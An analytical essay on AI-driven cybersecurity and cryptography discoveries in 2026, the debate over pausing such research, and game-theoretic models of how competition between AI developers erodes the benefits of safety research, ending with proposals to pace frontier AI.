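AI companies try to give defenders more time by controlling who can use their strongest models. Project Glasswing later grew to around 200 organisations, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest cyber abilities at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

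Anthropic released one underlying model under two names that November. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to the public and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access. This arrangement limits what the public can do with the model rather than denying them access, so it depends on both the safeguards and the checks on applicants.

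Restricted release differs somewhat from what Hendrycks and colleagues recommended, because Mythos is valuable to defenders for its ability to find ways into systems, which attackers could also use. The restrictions favour defence by controlling who can use the model and when. Glasswing's 10,000 discoveries suggest that researchers who avoided every tool with an offensive use would have given up a great deal.

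The benefits reach many people outside the programme. If one of its members repairs a flaw in a widely used web browser, everyone who updates the browser is safer. But a small hospital with unusual software benefits little unless someone examines that software too. A few months later, the hospital will also face attackers with models comparable to Mythos, and it may never have had access to Mythos itself.

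Restricted release could also worsen the cybersecurity dilemma. If a private American company gives NATO an excellent tool for finding vulnerabilities, Russia or China may see this as arming one side. NATO may intend only to protect its own networks, but it would struggle to prove that to a rival. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's framework helps identify this danger, which a count of repaired flaws would not show.

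### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them by relying on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. Much of the internet uses RSA and elliptic-curve methods, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. Governments and companies are therefore replacing them with "post-quantum" methods. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards for these in 2024. A weakness in one of these methods is worse than an ordinary software flaw because it affects every program that uses the method.

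The first major AI finding of the year was a weakness in HAWK, a candidate post-quantum digital signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find it. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

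HAWK had been open to public attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review, according to *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* in the newsletter qtonicquantum. The new attack cut the estimated effort of breaking its smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, before publishing the result, and they withdrew the candidate within 17 hours of publication. No user had to change anything. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was still choosing its new methods.

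On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's standards use "structured" lattices, whose regular patterns make them efficient. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA creates digital signatures. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

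A toy example shows how a method can be faster in theory and slower in practice. Suppose that breaking a key of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps with the old method and 1,000,000 × *n*² with the new one. The new method is slower for keys smaller than 30 and faster for keys of size 30 or more. Anthropic's algorithm is far more complicated, but it has a similar crossover point, and the key sizes in the NIST standards are below it.

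The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, examined the findings and concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard. It also found that, at the sizes in use, the attack would need more computing power than the best attacks already known. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports the group's estimate of how many quantum operations the attack would need, a number with at least 302 digits. The panel thought it reasonable to expect improved versions of the attack.

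Anthropic said that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and that the other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured ones. NIST reviewed the research and said on 3 December that it still had confidence in its standards (Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*). These judgements are compatible, because a method can be safe now but somewhat less certain to be safe in twenty years.

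The review group advised continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography while preparing for further surprises. It recommended hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both. If one method has a 10% chance of failing within a decade and the other a 5% chance, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.5%. That figure depends on the failures being independent, so the group wanted the methods to have different mathematical foundations.

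It also recommended cryptographic agility, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines as the ability to replace algorithms while preserving security and ongoing operations. With an agile system, the hospital from the earlier example could switch to a new algorithm through an update instead of buying new equipment.

### The weaknesses that remain secret

The more urgent discovery is still mostly secret. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were not publishing their methods.

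The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government systems and spies on foreign ones, had announced three days earlier that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in use. It urged operators of national security systems to replace that cryptography faster. Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are, but two companies and the security agencies of two countries agree that they exist.

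Replacing cryptography takes much longer than withdrawing a candidate. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* lists the deadlines that the US government set in June. Its most important systems must use post-quantum methods for key agreement by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031, and the remaining systems should follow by 2035. Many applications and devices come with their own cryptography, so an organisation has to update each one separately. Compared with HAWK's 17 hours, these timescales show how much easier it is to deal with a weakness before anyone depends on the method.

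After the discoveries, OpenAI and Anthropic moved their own target from several years away to the first half of 2027. NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods but gave no dates. The discoveries seem to have sped up work that the general threat from quantum computers had not made urgent enough.

### Whether to pause the research

According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research and leave any further work to small teams that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The article's text, which interstice (2026) reposted on LessWrong, adds that intelligence officials feared China might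 steal the work and that it was unclear whether every company had paused.

In their joint statement, the companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they did not announce a pause. They had, however, restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had reportedly told staff to stop using its models to attack encryption, because a major breakthrough could "melt the internet" (The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*).

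The companies cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), an essay by Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser distinguishes delaying disclosure from slowing discovery. She supports giving defenders time to respond before anyone publishes a dangerous weakness. But she argues that people trust modern cryptography because researchers have spent decades trying to break it, and that nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without that interest share her view of open scrutiny.

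Which side is right depends on timing. Suppose attackers would find a weakness on their own in four years, and users need three years after a warning to replace the affected cryptography.

| What the companies do | Warning | Attackers learn of the weakness | Replacement complete | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find it now and keep the details secret | Now | Year 4 | Year 3 | None |
| Find it now, but someone steals it after a year | Now | Year 1 | Year 3 | 2 years |
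| Pause for two years, then find it | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 year |

Research is better than a pause if the companies can keep their findings secret, and worse if they can't. Goldwasser's argument is therefore strongest when combined with the NSA's concern about theft. AI companies' recent record gives some reason to doubt that they can keep secrets, since Anthropic failed to notice for some time that its cybersecurity tests had an open internet connection.

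The table leaves out messages that attackers have already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later (WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*), and replacing the cryptography in three years will not protect data they took this year. This makes an early warning more valuable. On the other hand, governments already knew about the threat from quantum computers, so they could have told everyone to hurry without looking for new weaknesses. They had been telling people to hurry for years, with limited success.

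OpenAI and Anthropic made their discoveries separately, which supports part of Goldwasser's case, because if only one company had paused, the other would still have found weaknesses. Their separate discoveries are weaker evidence about adversaries, because both companies have unusually strong unreleased models and a Chinese laboratory might need months or years longer. But a delay of months would do little to protect systems that will take until the 2030s to replace.

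Secrecy also has drawbacks. Anthropic shared its lattice results privately in November, and rumours spread that someone had broken RSA. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked why the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" when it could have said sooner that deployed systems were safe (The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026)). That criticism is fair for the lattice papers, but early reassurance would be a poor rule for the other weaknesses, since details about what is safe might help attackers guess where the weaknesses are.

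### Better tools or better coordination

Hendrycks and colleagues' framework implies that researchers should build AI tools early to find and repair flaws. That advice has held up well, even though the capability came mostly from general models rather than specialised safety research. Their preference for clearly defensive techniques has held up less well, especially in cryptography, where the research on HAWK produced a more powerful attack but also kept a weak method out of use.

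Zwetsloot and Dafoe's framework would have directed attention to the people who must act on a discovery. Someone must set deadlines, and companies that communicate with one another must adopt compatible methods. On 2 December, nine large technology companies publicly backed the government's guidance. This makes the change easier for each of them, because a browser gains little from a new method until the websites it connects to also support it.

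On present evidence, more of any additional money or time should go to coordination than to another tool for finding flaws. AI already finds flaws faster than people can verify and repair them, and the slowest steps are in hospitals, government offices and factories. Technical researchers can still help with those steps by automating repairs, building detectors for machines that nobody can update, and making cryptography easier to replace.

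Coordination between rival states is much less advanced. The NSA now knows of weaknesses in cryptography used worldwide, and it could exploit them until users switch to something better. By urging everyone to switch, it is giving up part of that advantage, which is reassuring. However, a Chinese official cannot check whether the agency is exploiting the weaknesses in the meantime, and may conclude that China should look for weaknesses to exploit too.

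## Whether safety research lowers risk when developers compete

A company that learns to build safer AI can run less risk at its present speed, or go faster at its present risk. A close rival makes the second choice more tempting, so competition might cancel out all the safety that researchers gain. This is a serious structural objection to any programme for reducing hazards, because it applies even when the research succeeds.

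Suppose the chance of disaster in a year equals the technical risk of each step in AI development multiplied by the number of steps companies take that year. With a technical risk of 0.02 and 5 steps a year, the chance is 10%. Researchers then halve the technical risk to 0.01.

| Speed after the improvement | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 5 (no change) | 5% |
| 8 | 8% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 12 | 12% |

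If safety research halves technical risk, the overall risk falls only if companies less than double their speed. Bigger improvements are harder to cancel. An 11% increase in speed cancels a 10% cut in technical risk, but companies would have to go ten times as fast to cancel a 90% cut. Researchers have built models of technology races to study how fast companies would choose to go, which this arithmetic doesn't explain.

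### A race to build the first AI

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

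Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* if the AI works, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

*s* = μ/(*en*)

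If this is more than 1, they choose complete safety. Safety is therefore lower when there are more teams or more enmity, and higher when μ is large, because skill then matters more than skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
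|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because a weak team then has a reason to take more risks, and a leader with a close rival has a reason to drop precautions.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which dividing an industry's resources among more companies shifts those resources from safety to speed. But *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing companies may also delay their products to learn from their rivals' experiments.

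### Cheaper precautions and safer shortcuts

The 2013 model takes safety technology as given, but two small extensions show that different kinds of safety research can have opposite effects. Both extensions start from two teams with an enmity of 1 and no information, who face a 25% chance of disaster.

Some research reduces how far precautions set a team back. A faster testing tool, for instance, would let a team check its AI just as thoroughly in less time. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only *k* units, where *k* is less than 1, the same reasoning gives *s* = μ/(*ken*). Reducing *k* from 1 to 0.75 is then enough for both teams to choose complete safety.

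Other research makes it less dangerous to skip precautions. Suppose it lowers the chance of disaster for a team that skips them from 1 − *s* to *t*(1 − *s*), where *t* is between 0 and 1. Each team then has less to fear from skipping precautions, so it skips more of them.

| Danger of a shortcut, compared with before | Safety level the teams choose | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 | 25% |
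| 80% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 10% | 0 | 10% |

In the model, halving the danger of every shortcut doubles the chance of disaster, because both teams abandon all their precautions. Further research then lowers the risk, but it must remove more than three quarters of the original danger in total to make the teams safer than they were at the start. These figures depend heavily on the model's simple assumptions. The difference between the two kinds of research probably holds more generally, because making precautions easier to take reduces what a company gains by being reckless, while making shortcuts safer reduces what it loses.

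### The safety-performance trade-off

Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three co-authors developed a more flexible model of the safety-performance trade-off, in which more safety means less speed, less usefulness or a weaker competitive position. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains the model's main results. A safety breakthrough lets companies build an equally capable system at less risk, but they may instead build a more capable system to beat their rivals, and this competition can erase the breakthrough's whole benefit.

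A safety improvement lowers risk if companies are already near a "performance boundary", where further performance is too expensive to pursue, because they can't easily turn the extra safety into performance. Small improvements therefore lower risk most reliably when companies care little about safety, since companies that have been holding back for safety's sake have more room to increase performance.

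*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that learn about a risky technology over time. At the highest of three levels of knowledge, the technology is safe. Below that level, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. The first state to succeed gains a lasting advantage, but a disaster is worse for both than losing the race.

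In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. The states' behaviour depends on the chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster each time a state tries to use it:

- **Above about 20%:** neither state uses the technology while one is ahead. If the other catches up, both use only the weaker version.
- **Between about 17% and 20%:** the state that is behind still waits, but both use the most powerful version if it catches up.
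- **Below about 17%:** both always use the most powerful version they can build.

Researchers who reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, while reducing it to almost nothing would make one less likely. The model often has several possible outcomes, and these results are for the safest one in each range.

Autonomous weapons are a similar case. Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that major powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of horrific mistakes. A moderate improvement in safety might persuade a government that such weapons were safe enough to field, even though substantial risks remained.

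The best approach for safety researchers depends on the enmity between rivals. Bitter rivals may already be using their most powerful technology, in which case making it safer reduces the risk. If rivals are holding back from using it, researchers might do better to wait until they can offer a large improvement, or to work on a less powerful version that states could use instead. Lower enmity never increases the risk in this model. A state that is far behind tends to give up, but a capable one that trails a bitter rival may gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that the shared risk then falls if the trailing state catches up.

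Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that safety research would cause a net increase in risk, because in the more flexible model this requires two restrictive assumptions. One is that the improvement works at every level of performance, and the other concerns how the winner of the race is determined. More plausibly, competition will use up part of the safety gain.

### How much of the gain people give back

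Risk compensation occurs when people take more risks because an activity has become safer. Seat belts and bicycle helmets are the usual examples, and the extra risk-taking generally reduces their benefit without eliminating it. A seat belt cuts a driver's risk of dying in a serious crash by roughly half, so drivers would need to have about twice as many serious crashes to cancel the benefit. Few people would want that many crashes, even if they expected to survive them. AI companies may have a stronger incentive to take extra risks, because a company that gets ahead of its competitors might win a market, while a driver gains little by arriving before other drivers.

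Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when speed does bring a reward. They put 338 participants into two-player races. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also added to the player's risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version.

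Players did not make unsafe choices noticeably more often when the maximum risk was 60% than when it was 90%, which is some evidence against strong risk compensation. The opponent's behaviour mattered more. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one, and players who were behind also tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these last two analyses in advance, and the players were not AI developers. A setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would harm others too.

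*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how three hypothetical AI companies would respond to a safety breakthrough. They start with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a pessimistic figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If safety research became 25% more productive and no company sped up, the chance would fall to 63%. The companies instead raise the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. No experiment can measure how real companies would respond to such a breakthrough.

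Competition therefore cancels about a quarter of the gain. Across Gan's cases with more productive safety research, the share ranges from 26% to 34%. These numbers illustrate how competition can cancel a substantial part of safety research's benefit while leaving most of it. They don't forecast what real companies will do.

### The reply from systemic safety

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted early research to make safety features cheaper. In the race models, this corresponds to lowering the cost of precautions rather than making it less dangerous to skip them. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager use the term "safety tax" in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) when discussing the choice between spending on safety and spending on performance. A company has less reason to skip precautions when this tax is lower.

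Hendrycks and colleagues also expected ready-made solutions to let regulators ask for more, and this part of their argument is even stronger. In the opening example, if a rule keeps speed at 5, halving the technical risk halves the chance of disaster. Better research and limits on speed therefore support each other, and if competition would otherwise absorb safety gains, that is a reason to want both.

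Safety research may even make it easier for developers to agree on restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that face a shared risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of a rising safety threshold. The threshold represents progress in alignment research or in society's preparations. Companies that keep pace with it run no risk, but they grow more slowly than companies that race.

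Faster safety progress reduces the profit growth that both companies give up by not racing. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both race. If the threshold rises at a fifth of racing speed, the companies can grow by only 2% while keeping pace with it, so they prefer restraint only if racing carries a risk of disaster of more than 8% a year. If the threshold rises at four fifths of racing speed, they can grow by 8% safely, and they prefer restraint if the risk is above 2%.

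Fudenberg and Koh found that faster safety progress lets profit-seeking companies sustain restraint under more conditions, and that racing then sustains itself under fewer. But even if safety progressed almost as fast as the companies could race, they might still race because each expected the other to.

Another objection is that some companies may not use the research. The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* raises the concern that cautious companies may accept burdensome safety measures while reckless ones ignore them and gain ground. This is a good reason to prefer less burdensome measures, and to require them of every company once they work. But the burden on companies isn't the only obstacle. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes the loss of usefulness as an important predictor of whether a safety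 measure is politically feasible, but perhaps not the main one.

In Gan's calculation, competition wastes part of the safety research but also leaves far more risk for the rest to reduce. More productive safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 9 percentage points when the companies race, but by only 1 point under a common rule on research speed, because the rule has already cut the chance to about 6%.

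### The arguments for and against racing

Some people accept that racing is dangerous and still recommend it. *Against racing to AGI* sets out their case and then rejects it. They assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first will be able to dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who gets it first, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote an influential forecast in 2024, argued that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Supporters add that alignment researchers need advanced models to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

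On these assumptions, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The table gives one country's payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

*Against racing to AGI* objects that racing makes catastrophes more likely for everyone, including the winner, through misaligned AI, preventive war and other dangers. It also questions whether winning would bring complete domination. Subtracting 2 from every outcome in which anyone races shows how the added risk of catastrophe can change the decision. Holding back is then worth 3 if the rival also holds back and −2 if the rival races, while racing is worth 2 if the rival holds back and 0 if it races. A country should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

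With these payoffs, racing is still the better choice if the rival is certain to race. The paper accepts that racing may be warranted in that case, but argues that such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence its rival through cooperation or deterrence. In practice, racing also makes the rival less likely to hold back.

An article in Lawfare makes the more basic objection that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals rapidly copy and reverse-engineer the leader's discoveries, so racing ahead may speed them up too. This objection also applies to several of the formal models. If it is right, a lead is worth less than advocates of racing assume. Their best answer may be that even a temporary lead can matter in a war or a crisis.

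The safety-performance research gives limited support to the idea that a large lead is safer, because a rival that is far behind may give up. But a smaller lead over a capable and hostile rival can be more dangerous than a tie, and no government can be sure which kind of lead it has.

### Whether one company can slow down alone

A company that holds back might persuade others to follow. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that develop a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. When the danger is high compared with the profit from continuing, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can immediately see the other stop, both will stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will follow. If there is a long enough delay before each learns that the other has stopped, or if the companies have too little trust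 in each other's rationality, they may keep racing until disaster strikes.

Gan's model is less encouraging. If one of the three companies cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three, the other two cut theirs only partly, from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, and this drop is 27% of what a common rule would achieve. By the one-agent test, that risk is only partly structural, since one company can lower it by 18 percentage points. But doing so would reduce the company's chance of commercial leadership.

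Company leaders have described the problem in similar terms. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. By July, OpenAI's Sam Altman had also discussed a "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

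These statements are evidence of what leaders believe, or want others to believe. They don't include an example of a company cancelling a safety test or bringing forward a release because of a rival. Leaders also have a reason to emphasise competition, since it makes their choices look less voluntary. Stronger evidence would be an internal record that a company dropped a planned safeguard and cited a competitor as a reason.

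The evidence about what can slow a company down is better. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped changing its main training environments for about a month, which shows that a company can slow part of its work alone. Governments caused more visible delays. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported. None of these cases shows that a company could hold back for years while its rivals continued.

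### The proposals to pace AI

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause. Their request makes sense if nobody can yet check whether rivals are keeping an agreement, the problem that verification research addresses.

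Amodei called for slower development in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea. Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan therefore expects the race to continue at the same speed, though audits could still make it safer.

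In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed binding rules instead, though Amodei opposes a general pause. Frontier companies would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, and the government could block dangerous training. The companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait is shorter than the four to seven months by which the best closed models recently led open ones in cyber ability, so the leading companies could keep some of their advantage.

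David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself. The charge has some merit, because a large company can afford evaluators and legal advice more easily than a new competitor can, and the rules would begin to apply just as that competitor reached the frontier. But a rule can benefit established companies and also reduce a real danger. It would be fairer to judge the plan by whether a cheaper or simpler rule would protect the public equally well.

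Companies that try to agree on a slower pace risk breaking competition law, which generally forbids rivals from jointly limiting what they produce. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

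Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems sensible for shared safety methods. Under existing US guidance, officials weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint research and standard-setting, and clearer advice could help companies judge which discussions are legally safe. An agreement to release models more slowly is harder to defend because it resembles a cartel's agreement to restrict supply. If Congress set the pace by law, companies could slow down together without a private agreement.
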